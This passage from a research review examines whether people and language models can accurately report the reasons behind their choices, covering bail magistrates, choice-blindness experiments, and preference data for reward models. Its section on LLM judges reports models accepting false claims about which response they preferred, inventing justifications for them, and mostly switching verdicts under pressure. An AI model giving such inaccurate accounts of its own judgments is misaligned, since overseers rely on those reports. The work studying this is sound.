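The fitted cue may also have been the wrong one. Predicting a punitive decision every time would have been right on about 55% of the fitting cases, so 74% is a modest improvement for a model fitted by picking the best of nine cues. Five magistrates had models that used the defendant's race, alone or with other cues, and four of the five were harder on white defendants. This could be a real bias, but with so few cases, chance will sometimes produce such a pattern.

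Dhami also found that, on average, magistrates ranked the cues named in the law higher than those cues ranked in the models fitted to their decisions, and ranked cues such as gender lower. The magistrates may have been reporting what they ought to consider, but the same pattern would appear even if they had all answered accurately, provided that chance picked many of the cues in the models. Gender would then appear in the models more often than magistrates reported using it, and the legal cues less often.

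### Following the prosecution

Dhami's second study has a firmer basis because it used real hearings. Between November 1997 and February 1998, Dhami and a student observed two courts and recorded 342 decisions along with 25 cues. The magistrates were largely unaware that anyone was studying them. Dhami fitted the three models to part of the data from each court and tested them on 60 other cases, repeating this with ten random divisions of the data. The Matching Heuristic correctly predicted about 92% of the test decisions in one court and 86% in the other, compared with 80% and 73% for Franklin's rule.

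In the first court, the heuristic predicted a punitive decision if the prosecution had asked for conditions or opposed bail. If the prosecution had done neither, the heuristic checked whether an earlier court had been punitive, and then whether the police had. In the second court, it checked whether the defendant had a previous conviction for a similar offence, then whether the police had been punitive, and then whether an earlier court had.

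Dhami then wrote to the magistrates and asked them to list the information they regarded as important. In the first court, 28 of 55 replied. Two mentioned the prosecution's request and two the previous court's decision. In the second court, 25 of 56 replied, and nine of them mentioned previous convictions, the first cue in their court's model. No respondent in either court mentioned the police. The magistrates mostly listed factors they must consider under the Bail Act 1976.

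In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), the published account of this research, Dhami concludes that the magistrates were "passing the buck" to the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. One objection is that a prosecutor may oppose bail because the offence is serious. A magistrate who cares only about the offence will then usually agree with the prosecutor, and the model will assign weight to the prosecutor's request. Dhami replies that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases. This answers the objection only for the characteristics that the observers recorded. A prosecutor's argument may contain details that they did not record, and a magistrate who finds it persuasive might truthfully say that she considered the risk to the public.

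The stated and actual weights also come from different sources. Groups of magistrates made most of the bail decisions, whereas individuals answered the questionnaire, and they described their decisions in general, not their reasons in particular cases.

Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, did not reproduce the heuristic's advantage. In 639 files from traffic courts, the Matching Heuristic did not beat models that weigh several cues, though it came close while using only a fraction of the information. When two models predict about equally well, a judge's self-insight is hard to score, because her statement that she weighs many things agrees with one model and contradicts the other.

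Burglars were better than magistrates at identifying the cues behind their own judgments. *Simply criminal* describes research in which burglars judged whether somebody was at home. The Matching Heuristic again predicted their judgments better than Franklin's rule did. The most important cue in the models of their judgments was whether there was a vehicle outside, and most burglars correctly identified the most important cue in their own models. Their answers to an open-ended question also matched the models better than their ratings did.

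The two groups and their tasks differ in many ways, but one difference may be especially relevant. A statute lists what a magistrate should consider, which gives her a ready-made set of respectable answers, whereas a burglar has no official criteria for judging whether a house is empty. If this explains the difference in results, stated weights should be least reliable where official criteria are clearest, because people can recite the criteria instead of thinking about what they did.

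### Recognising one's own weights

People rarely have to rank nine cues or express what matters to them as a list of numbers, and they may know what matters in some other form. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, therefore tested whether people could recognize their own weights. Participants were poor at stating their weights, but they could often pick out the weights fitted to their own judgments from a set. At least part of the failure in earlier studies may come from asking people to state their weights as numbers.

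This kind of test is useful when the other weights in the set come from other people, because shared theories about what matters would not help much. Those theories let outsiders guess the reports in Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant study, but here they would lead everyone to choose the same weights, and most people would be wrong.

But people can recognize their own weights without knowing them precisely. If the renter knows only that rent matters most to her, she may be able to pick out her weights from five sets, provided that the other four belong to people who put something else first. She still could not say whether size mattered twice as much as commute or five times as much.

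*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a similar test with 32 British family doctors. The doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included other doctors' policies. The doctors had stated some of these policies themselves, and the researchers had fitted the others to the doctors' prescribing. The doctors were no better at identifying their own stated policies than their own fitted ones.

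That is surprising, because a doctor could have recognised her stated policy by remembering what she had said. Perhaps she knows her habits fairly well but expresses them badly, so the fitted policy looks as familiar as her own words. Or perhaps she made up the stated weights when asked and then forgot them. The first explanation fits Reilly and Doherty's results. The second is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people infer their reasons rather than recall them. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking the same doctors to state their weights again some weeks later, since improvised weights should change more than fitted ones.

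In a second study from the same article, the researchers recorded what information 30 doctors selected while making judgments about prescriptions. This helps because a doctor may call information "important" to mean that she considers it or that it affects her decision. Suppose a doctor checks whether each patient smokes but prescribes the same drug either way. Smoking will have no fitted weight, so if she calls it important, she will appear to lack insight, even though she considered it every time. Some of the magistrates may likewise have considered community ties without basing their decisions on them, and a comparison of weights alone would count these magistrates as mistaken.

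### Homes and films

The best evidence that people know their own weights comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Morris and colleagues recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. In two of these, participants chose between hypothetical homes to rent. In the third, they chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of them. Each participant made 100 choices between options that differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

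Afterwards, the participants described their weights in three ways. They rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and selected the one they had used most. They also reported whether they had used each of three shortcuts: deciding by a single attribute, treating all the attributes they cared about as equally important, and considering only which option was better on an attribute, not by how much.

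These reports were necessary because participants differed in how they chose. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone adds up graded weights, as in the formula for the flats. When Morris and colleagues fitted several models to each person's choices, this one best described only 40% of participants. The others' reports would have looked less accurate than they were if the researchers had compared them with weights from the wrong model.

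Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between each participant's stated and fitted weights. It averaged 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, and most of them could say which, so their correlations were nearly perfect. Without the participants who used only one attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

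As with the renter, some of this accuracy comes from knowing that people dislike traffic and like good kitchens. The researchers therefore recruited two more groups as observers. They showed each observer all the choices made by one of the original participants, and paid more for more accurate guesses about that person's weights. If the participants were only applying common sense or drawing conclusions from their own choices, the observers should have been just as accurate. But the participants' correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though nobody had paid them to be accurate. For homes, their stated weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' guesses did, and for films they explained five times as much.

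The participants therefore passed a harder version of Nisbett and Wilson's test, because the observers whose guesses they were compared with had seen the decisions. They might still have had an advantage unrelated to introspection. For example, a woman who has always hated small rooms can say that size mattered without noticing anything about these particular choices. Morris and colleagues think such prior knowledge explains little of the participants' advantage, because participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to their partner were no better at guessing.

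Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes than about what had mattered to them. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with about 17% by chance. In this report's terms, they were better at reporting the actual basis of their decisions than at giving a process report.

Specialists did not expect participants to know their weights so well. Morris and colleagues described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The average prediction was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, from three people. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32.

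The number of cases probably explains part of why these participants did so much better than the magistrates. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed many trials to measure one person's weights accurately, so they used 100 for nine attributes. Dhami had only 27 cases for nine attributes, and errors in the fitted weights will make even a perfect report look inaccurate. The renters also had no official criteria to meet, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose.

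Accuracy in the study varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and neither a reasoning test nor people's descriptions of their own insight predicted who would do well, so a company couldn't find the annotators who give accurate reasons by asking them how self-aware they are. The method also measures awareness only of the attributes that the researchers included. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the two options, which kept order from distorting the weights, but they did not ask participants about its effect. Somebody could report all nine weights perfectly and still slightly prefer whichever home came first, just as the shoppers preferred the stockings on the right.

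### Random tastes for Macbeth

Researchers can only estimate the true weights behind a person's judgments, but they can train a language model to use weights they have chosen. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from mid-2024.

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers, who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Each option had five attributes, and for each decision-maker a computer gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers used the weights to work out 50 choices for each character and trained both models on the resulting 5,000 examples, which showed the options and the choice but not the weights.

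Plunkett and colleagues then had each model make 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression to them. The fitted weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the intended weights. Next, the researchers gave each model ten more pairs of options per character and asked it to rate how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without reporting its decision. They averaged the ten answers and compared them with the weights fitted to the model's own choices.

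The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The reports therefore accounted for about 29% and 25% of the variation in the weights (the squares of the correlations). They were far from a full account of the models' choices, but the correlations were well above zero, and the researchers took care to rule out the easiest ways to produce them.

Common sense cannot explain it, because the weights were random. But the training was imperfect, and where a model failed to learn a weight, it might have kept an ordinary preference that anyone could guess. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues gave the same questions to the original models, which had not had the special training. The original models' answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

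The models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier answers, because Plunkett and colleagues collected every choice and every report in a separate conversation, with no previous choices in the input. Even if a model silently worked out which of two condos it would pick before reporting its weights, that choice would reveal very little about five separate weights.

The design doesn't rule out another kind of inference. The training examples included 50 choices by Macbeth, enough to work out roughly what he likes. Training might have taught the model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and, separately, to describe him as someone who likes low ceilings. Its reports would then agree with its choices because both came from the same examples, not because it had access to how it was choosing. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they don't know whether the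 models introspect. One test would be to alter a trained model's choices by some means other than new examples of Macbeth's taste and see whether its reports change too.

For many practical purposes, it doesn't matter which explanation is right, because a report that matches the weights behind the choices is faithful wherever it came from. It does matter when something other than the training examples changes how the model chooses, because a separately learned description would then be out of date.

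### Practice at reporting

Plunkett and colleagues also tried to make the models more accurate. They gave each model the correct weights for 50 of the characters as example answers and tested it on the other 50. They then swapped the halves, repeated the test and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have copied the answers, because one character's weights contain no information about another's.

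They then tested preferences that nobody had trained into the models. They introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, so the models had to infer what each character would like. Practice on the original characters also improved these reports, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This last result is the most interesting for anyone who wants explanations from ordinary models, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Common sense is now some help in guessing the weights, because the models' native preferences are presumably fairly conventional. Some of the improvement might also come from learning how to use the scale. The prompt's phrase "how heavily" could be read as a question about importance, which would lead a model to give a high positive number to an attribute it wanted to avoid. The practice examples contained many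 negative numbers and would have corrected this. As the example of the flats showed, getting the signs right can raise a correlation a lot without improving the ranking of attributes by importance. Comparing only the sizes of the weights before and after practice, ignoring their signs, would show how much of the gain remains.

Plunkett and colleagues say their trained models are about as accurate as people, citing the correlation of roughly 0.80 from Morris and colleagues. That figure averages correlations calculated separately for each person, while the models' figures pool all 500 attributes. The closest human figures, which also pool participants, are 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. On these numbers the trained models do at least as well as people, though they had five attributes to report and people had nine. The models had also practised with the correct answers, which the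 human participants did not have.

OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o, so these correlations are weak evidence of how a current one would perform. The prompt also made reporting easier by listing the five attributes and requiring a number for each, so the model could not leave one out. Plunkett and colleagues point out that they measured what models can report when asked, whereas most research on chains of thought examines what models mention without being asked. A model that gives an accurate weight for ceiling height when asked might still write a paragraph about Macbeth's condo without mentioning the ceiling.

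## Swapped choices: annotators who justify an answer they did not pick

The renters and film viewers in the studies of weights explained choices they had really made. An experimenter can also switch a person's choice after they make it, then ask them to explain the switched choice. If their reason fits only the option they turned down, it can't be why they chose as they did.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, swapped participants' choices between photographs of women's faces. The experimenter held up two photographs and asked which face was more attractive. He then laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained her choice. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph she had not chosen.

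Participants showed signs of noticing 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. In interviews afterwards, the researchers described the trick and let anyone who had suspected something sort through the photographs. Including all the swaps identified this way, participants detected no more than 26%. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Swaps between less similar faces were no easier to notice. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would notice such a swap.

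*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. The stockings study showed that position had influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which of them had given an incomplete reason. By swapping the photographs, an experimenter can identify a false reason given by an individual, as when a participant who chose a blonde is handed the photograph of the dark-haired woman they rejected and praises her dark hair as the reason for the choice. Some participants instead gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the smile of a woman whose photograph they were no longer holding. Other reasons were too general to fit one face better than the other.

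### One response on the page

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on annotators. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. For ten of the pairs, Wu asked for a reason on a new page that opened less than a second after the choice. The page showed one response, labeled as the one the annotator had selected as better. On four of these ten pages, it was the response she had rejected. The page didn't show the other response or whether she had picked A or B, so she had to rely on her memory.

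The 50 annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 annotators never objected. One pair of responses addressed why people call Lucifer the "morning star". An annotator chose the response that explained the link with Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised this response as specific and accurate, citing the remark about the moon and the sun.

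Wu sorted the justifications by the response they described.

| What the annotator wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the response she had selected | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that matches only the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that matches only the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| A vague reason that could match either | 71 | 35.5% |

The morning-star case belongs in the third row, which contains the clearest evidence of confabulation. But more annotators described the response they had actually chosen, even though the page showed the other one. They may have written from memory without reading the page. In an earlier experiment, Johansson and colleagues used eye-tracking to confirm that participants looked at the swapped picture, but Wu had no such check. We could learn very little about a choice from the reasons in the last row, such as "Good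 response. I like it", even without a swap.

Wu's figure of 91% undetected also depends on a strict rule, under which a justification counted as a detection only if the annotator explicitly said that the response was not the one she had selected. If she complained that it was poor, the swap counted as undetected. Also counting every reason in the second row as a detection would raise the detection rate from 9% to 43.5%.

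Fifty people are enough to show that most swaps on such a page pass without an objection. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share that pass. This is slightly too narrow because it treats the 200 swaps as independent, when 11 people made all 18 objections. The sample is too small to compare different kinds of annotator, and professionals may behave differently from people on Prolific. Language models first sorted the justifications, and Wu checked the results by hand. The paper is a preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed.

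### Noticing without saying so

Some annotators may have noticed a swap and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in two experiments with 64 people. Participants made 30 choices on a computer, which swapped eight of them. Afterwards, the researchers explained the swaps and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

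In the experiment with colour photographs, participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time and later picked out 115 of the 138 they had not reported. In the face experiment, they reported 60% at the time but later picked out only 20 of the remaining 68. Participants' pupils widened more at swapped pictures than at unswapped ones, whether or not they reported the swap. This widening usually indicates surprise. Those who had not reported a swap often said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

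Picking out a pair afterwards doesn't prove that a participant noticed the swap at the time. She might see the two pictures together, remember explaining one of them, and realise that she prefers the other. But this can't explain every case, because 30 of the 41 people who saw colour photographs mentioned the changes before anyone told them about the trick. The results for faces leave more room for genuine choice blindness. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that the interviews in the original study had ruled out participants being afraid to speak up. Those interviews allowed for late detections, but a participant may also be reluctant to accuse an experimenter sitting opposite her.

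Wu's annotators also had a reason to keep quiet, because the website checked that each justification was long and varied enough. An annotator who noticed something odd could probably finish soonest by writing an ordinary reason. Nine people who had not objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. Wu takes this to show that people can be aware of a manipulation and still fail to resist it. A simpler explanation is that some of them noticed and went along with it.

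For Wu, it does not matter whether an annotator missed the swap or noticed it and said nothing, because annotation platforms collect verdicts and cannot record an unspoken doubt. But it matters a great deal for what the justifications show, because a justification is a confabulation only if the annotator believes it. An annotator who knows she picked the other response, and writes a reason anyway to get to the next page, has not misunderstood her own decision.

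### Reasons for choices people did make

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that the reasons people give for their actual choices are as suspect as those they give for swapped ones. Their raters compared explanations of swapped and unswapped choices and found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion. Wu found that when people did not detect a swap, their justifications were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. On what Johansson and colleagues call a radical reading, confabulation is normal and truthful reports need a special argument.

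Reasons given for swapped choices sound so similar to reasons given for ordinary ones that a listener can't tell them apart by style. People may still produce the two in different ways, just as a driver who remembers where she parked and one who misremembers can sound equally sure.

Even if people explain real and swapped choices in the same way, that method may work well in ordinary life. Suppose someone looks at the photograph in her hand and names what she finds attractive about it. Normally it is the one she chose, so the features she names will often be the reasons she chose it. If an experimenter has secretly handed her the other photograph, the same method will give a false answer.

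A swap also can't reveal what influenced the choice, because it happens after the participant has chosen. Choice blindness shows that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, but not how many of their other reasons are false.

The annotators may also have cared little about many of the pairs. Their choices matched the original dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, and random choices would have matched about half the time. Some pairs were probably near ties, and some annotators may have read carelessly. Annotators who barely preferred one response make a smaller error when they accept the other as their choice. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a swap when they had been more confident in their choice.

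### Whether any labels were wrong

In Wu's experiment, each annotator chose a response before the swap, and that choice was the label, so the swaps would not have reversed any labels if Wu had trained a reward model on them. Wu concludes that the way people give feedback shapes the data in ways that neither they nor the usual tests can detect, but the experiment doesn't show this for the annotators' verdicts.

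The swaps did leave some stated reasons that didn't match the annotators' choices. One annotator praised a clear list of steps that appeared only in the response she had rejected. Storing her comment with her original choice would pair praise for a list with a response that had none. But this happened because Wu deliberately showed her the wrong response, which a working annotation platform would not do.

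Swaps could affect labels if they changed later choices. Wu cites experiments in which swapped faces influenced people's later choices, and others in which reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. These findings are the best argument that choice blindness could alter training data. But Wu didn't show annotators the same pair again after a swap, and lists a repeat test as future work.

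Choice blindness also matters if a platform asks annotators to confirm verdicts it has already recorded. Wu mentions a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The error went unnoticed for months until somebody inspected the data by hand, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Wu's results suggest that people would be poor at catching such errors if they saw only the response recorded as their choice.

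In a separate experiment, Wu studied the effect of wrong labels by randomly reversing between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and training reward models on the altered data. The smaller model had 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the larger had 2 billion. Companies usually use much larger reward models.

To illustrate the results, suppose 90% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and someone reverses 20% of the labels. A's share of the labels falls to 74%, which is four fifths of its original 90% plus a fifth of B's 10%. Under the usual formula for reward models, A's lead in score falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The last column of the table gives Wu's results for the smaller model, in percentage points.

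| Labels reversed | Labels that favour A | A's lead in score | Accuracy lost in Wu's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | – |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

A stays ahead until half of the labels are wrong, so a test that checks only which response scores higher will show little damage before then. But A's lead shrinks as soon as some labels are wrong, and in this example it halves when about 19% are. The average lead halved at about 16% in Wu's smaller model and about 33% in the larger one.

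Wu treats the smaller lead as a loss of signal that the usual accuracy test misses. The warning about the test is useful, but the lead *should* shrink when the labels are less consistent, because the model has less reason to be confident. The changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model disagreed with a model trained on the original labels about which answer was better on 11% of the test pairs. With 30% reversed, they disagreed on 20%. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary variation between training runs.

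Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half of the labels were reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, which is unsurprising because reversing half of the labels at random removes all information about which response is better. Wu emphasises that the damaged models still gave the chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This would happen even with random scores, because adding candidates cannot lower the highest score.

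Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs whose two responses had the closest scores. The smaller model then reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, about twice as many as when Wu reversed a random 30%. Reversing the clearest 30% gave 23%. Wu argues that choice blindness affects close pairs most, so it may do more harm than random errors. But Wu's experiment simulated annotators who get nearly all the close pairs backwards, and annotators who can't decide between two responses will probably get only about half of them backwards.

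### Judges that can reread their answers

Companies can replace annotators with an *LLM judge*, a language model that compares or grades outputs. Wu tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 response pairs from HH-RLHF. Each model chose a response and explained why. Wu then told the model, matter-of-factly, that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Unlike the human annotators, the models still had their original answers in the conversation, so they could use that text to correct the mistake without any special knowledge of how they had decided.

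Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had initially given only the letter of the option they chose, without an explanation. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected nearly every false statement, and one accepted fewer than before. Wu's abstract mentions the rise to over 50% but omits that most models showed no significant increase.

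Even DeepSeek-R1's result is hard to interpret, because the letter was still in the conversation. The model may have failed to use it, or it may have done what the message asked and argued for the other response. In Wu's pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of 100 false statements. In the remaining case, it had first called response A unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it called the same response focused and clear, and found fault with B instead. The new explanation justified the response the message named, so it can't describe the basis of the original choice.

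Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their preference was weak, but Wu counted a preference as weak whenever it disagreed with the human label in the dataset. A model can disagree with an annotator and still strongly prefer one response, so this result isn't good evidence about cases where the model only slightly prefers one.

In another version, the message correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched 91.4% of the time; a coding error spoiled the test for two others. This was not choice blindness, because nobody had misled the models about what they chose. But unlike the swaps in the human experiment, the pressure changed their verdicts, so it could put wrong labels into a dataset if a judge's prompt revealed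 which response somebody wanted to win. Other planted cues can sway LLM judges similarly.

### Asking how instead of why

In the original face experiment, participants were asked to justify a choice while looking at a face they had not chosen. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated it with 30 students but varied the questioning. For two of the three planned swaps, the interviewer handed over the photograph and asked why the student had chosen it. For the third, the interviewer handed the photograph over face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes guiding the student back through the choice.

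The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what had happened next and how she knew she had decided, but never asked why she had chosen the face. If she started to generalise or defend her choice, the interviewer brought her back to the moment she made it. She turned the photograph over only at the end.

Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after a guided interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one. These totals include swaps they identified only at the end of the experiment, some with a good deal of prompting. The gap is still large under stricter counts. Students objected as soon as they saw the photograph in 8 of the 25 guided trials (32%) and 5 of the other 48 (10%). Adding the swaps they readily brought up around the time the researchers revealed the trick gives 17 of 25 (68%) and 9 of 48 (19%).

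Petitmengin and colleagues think that a student asked "why" can put together a justification from the photograph in front of her, whereas a student asked "how" turns to her memory of choosing. In the ordinary trials, students looked back and forth between the photograph and the interviewer, and mostly listed features of the face. In the guided interviews, they often looked into empty space and described what they had done. Some said they had zoomed in on the mouth, or laid one face over the other in their minds like tracing paper. Others said they had imagined greeting the woman and wondered how she would react.

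This resembles Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask people about one specific episode instead of asking for reasons. But the experiment changed several things at once. The interviewer repeatedly asked the students to picture the faces, which probably helped them remember which one they had chosen. The students also gave their account before they saw the swapped photograph, so the photograph couldn't mislead them. To find out which change mattered, the researchers could have asked "why" about another group of photographs while they were still face down.

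The interviewer also knew which photographs were false. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the interviews to make sure the interviewer had not suggested any details of the faces. They argue that separating the roles would have altered the card trick. An interviewer who knew about the swap could still have pressed harder for details that would expose it, perhaps without meaning to.

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were based on reliable memories. The detection rate is evidence that the students remembered the faces, but not that everything else in their descriptions was accurate. A student may remember that she chose the smiling woman and still be wrong that the smile was the reason. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest checking part of these accounts against recordings of eye movements. If a student says she started with the face on the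 left, the recording would show whether she did.

It isn't practical to interview an annotator for half an hour about every pair, but some of the method would be easy to copy. A website could ask her what she noticed before showing either response again, or keep both responses in view while she writes. Wu notes that professional platforms often do the latter, which would make a swap much easier to spot. Either change should help an annotator describe the response she chose, but wouldn't reveal whether she chose it for the quality she names or because it was longer or came first.

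## Written reasons in preference data, compared with what predicts the choices

An annotator can correctly describe the response she chose and still be wrong about why she chose it. Checking this requires comparing written reasons with the features that usually go with being chosen, which can only be found from many choices. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), has both the reasons and the choices. For each prompt, an annotator picked the best of four responses, and some also wrote why.

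Zhang and colleagues had found that a language model's usual responses to a prompt are too similar to reveal many preferences, just as a choice among four luxury hotels can't show that someone wants a cheap one. They therefore had a model write four responses that expressed diverse values. This also widened the range of reasons annotators could give. The list of differences in ripple-down rules similarly determined which features a pathologist could cite.

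In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed Community Alignment and six other preference datasets. Their method finds features that predict choices without using the written reasons, so they could compare those features with the reasons.

### Finding and naming the differences

The method starts with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues computed an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each response and subtracted response B's from response A's. The resulting list contains information about how the responses differ, but people can't interpret it directly.

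They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that compresses each of these differences into a few numbers and approximately reconstructs the original from them. It had 32 features, of which only four on average could be active (nonzero) for any one pair. Because of this limit, the network tends to learn contrasts that recur across many pairs. A feature's sign shows the direction of the contrast. If a feature represents lists, a positive value means that A is more list-like than B, a negative value means the opposite, and zero means that the network detected no such contrast.

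Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and describe how the responses differed. They did this five times per feature, using different pairs, to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and marked which response fitted each description better. They kept the description whose marks correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that correlation was not statistically significant. In Community Alignment, they kept 31 of the 32 features.

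The annotators' choices come in only at the last step, when the researchers fit a logistic regression for each feature, much like the one for the renter's flats. The chance that an annotator chose A is

1/(1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

where *z* is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the choices. Without ℓ, a feature that tends to appear in longer responses could get credit for their length. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which compares responses that have more of the feature than their rival with responses that have less, at equal length. A change of 48 percentage points, for example, is the gap between winning 26% of the time and winning 74%.

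Of the 31 features, 29 were statistically significant predictors of choices. Movva and colleagues point out that these are correlations, so a feature may not have caused anyone's choice. Each regression also includes only one feature and length, so the estimate for one feature can partly reflect others that often occur with it. Responses in prose rather than lists lose 48 points, and those that offer cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details lose 25. If the reflections usually come in prose, these two numbers partly measure the same preference.

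### What counts as a match

Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs with written reasons and asked GPT-5 whether each reason mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of the reasons, compared with 33.3% when they used four randomly chosen inactive features instead. They call the result surprising because they had expected the task to be hard, partly due to Nisbett and Wilson's findings.

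A third of the reasons matched features on which the two responses barely differed, so a match alone means little. Some reasons are vague enough to fit almost any good response. The 27-point gap does show that annotators often mention a real difference between the responses. The shoppers who praised the knit of one of four identical pairs of stockings had no such difference to mention.

However, an active feature marks a difference between two responses that may not have helped the chosen one win. GPT-5 was also instructed to ignore direction, so if an annotator liked a response for discussing AI, that reason would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The table shows reasons that Movva and colleagues list as matches, with each feature's effect across the whole dataset. Two features were originally worded in the negative, so their signs are reversed here.

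| What the annotator liked | Matching feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A list that made a cycling route easier to follow | Uses a list, not prose | +48 |
| Practical tips for booking a flight | Gives direct, practical suggestions | +36 |
| Basic shapes first, for someone learning to sketch | Emphasises gradual preparation | +13 |
| An alternative lifestyle in a bohemian quarter | Recommends places off the beaten path | −7 |
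| The social nature of an area | Emphasises community or social ties | −20 |

The last two annotators preferred responses with features that usually make a response less likely to be chosen. The regression describes the average annotator, so they may still have been right about themselves. When Movva and colleagues let the weights vary between people, the preference for lists varied most, and they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. If one of these people writes that she liked the flowing prose, she may be accurate even though her reason contradicts the strongest pattern in the dataset.

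A better test would compare each annotator's reasons with her own choices. Movva and colleagues have the data for this, since many annotators made enough choices for the researchers to estimate personal weights. If people who often mention lists also choose lists more consistently than others, their reasons contain information about their own preferences. Researchers could also show an outsider the pair and the annotator's choice and ask her to guess the reason, as Morris and colleagues did with the homes and films. An outsider's guesses might also match the active features 60% of the time, since anyone who reads both responses can see how they differ.

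A mismatch between an annotator's stated reason and the features that predict her choice is weak evidence against her. In one example, an annotator praised a plot outline as the most structured, while the strongest feature concerned time management, because the outline gave each part a length in minutes. Her description was arguably better. The method also can't detect whether a response is true. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so a reason such as "this one has the facts right" has little chance of matching any feature.

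In another of the listed non-matches, the annotator wrote that she liked a response for making it clear that Sketch, a design program, was made for iOS, but the response said macOS. The clear explanation may still have appealed to her, even though she misremembered it.

### Lists, prose and sustainability

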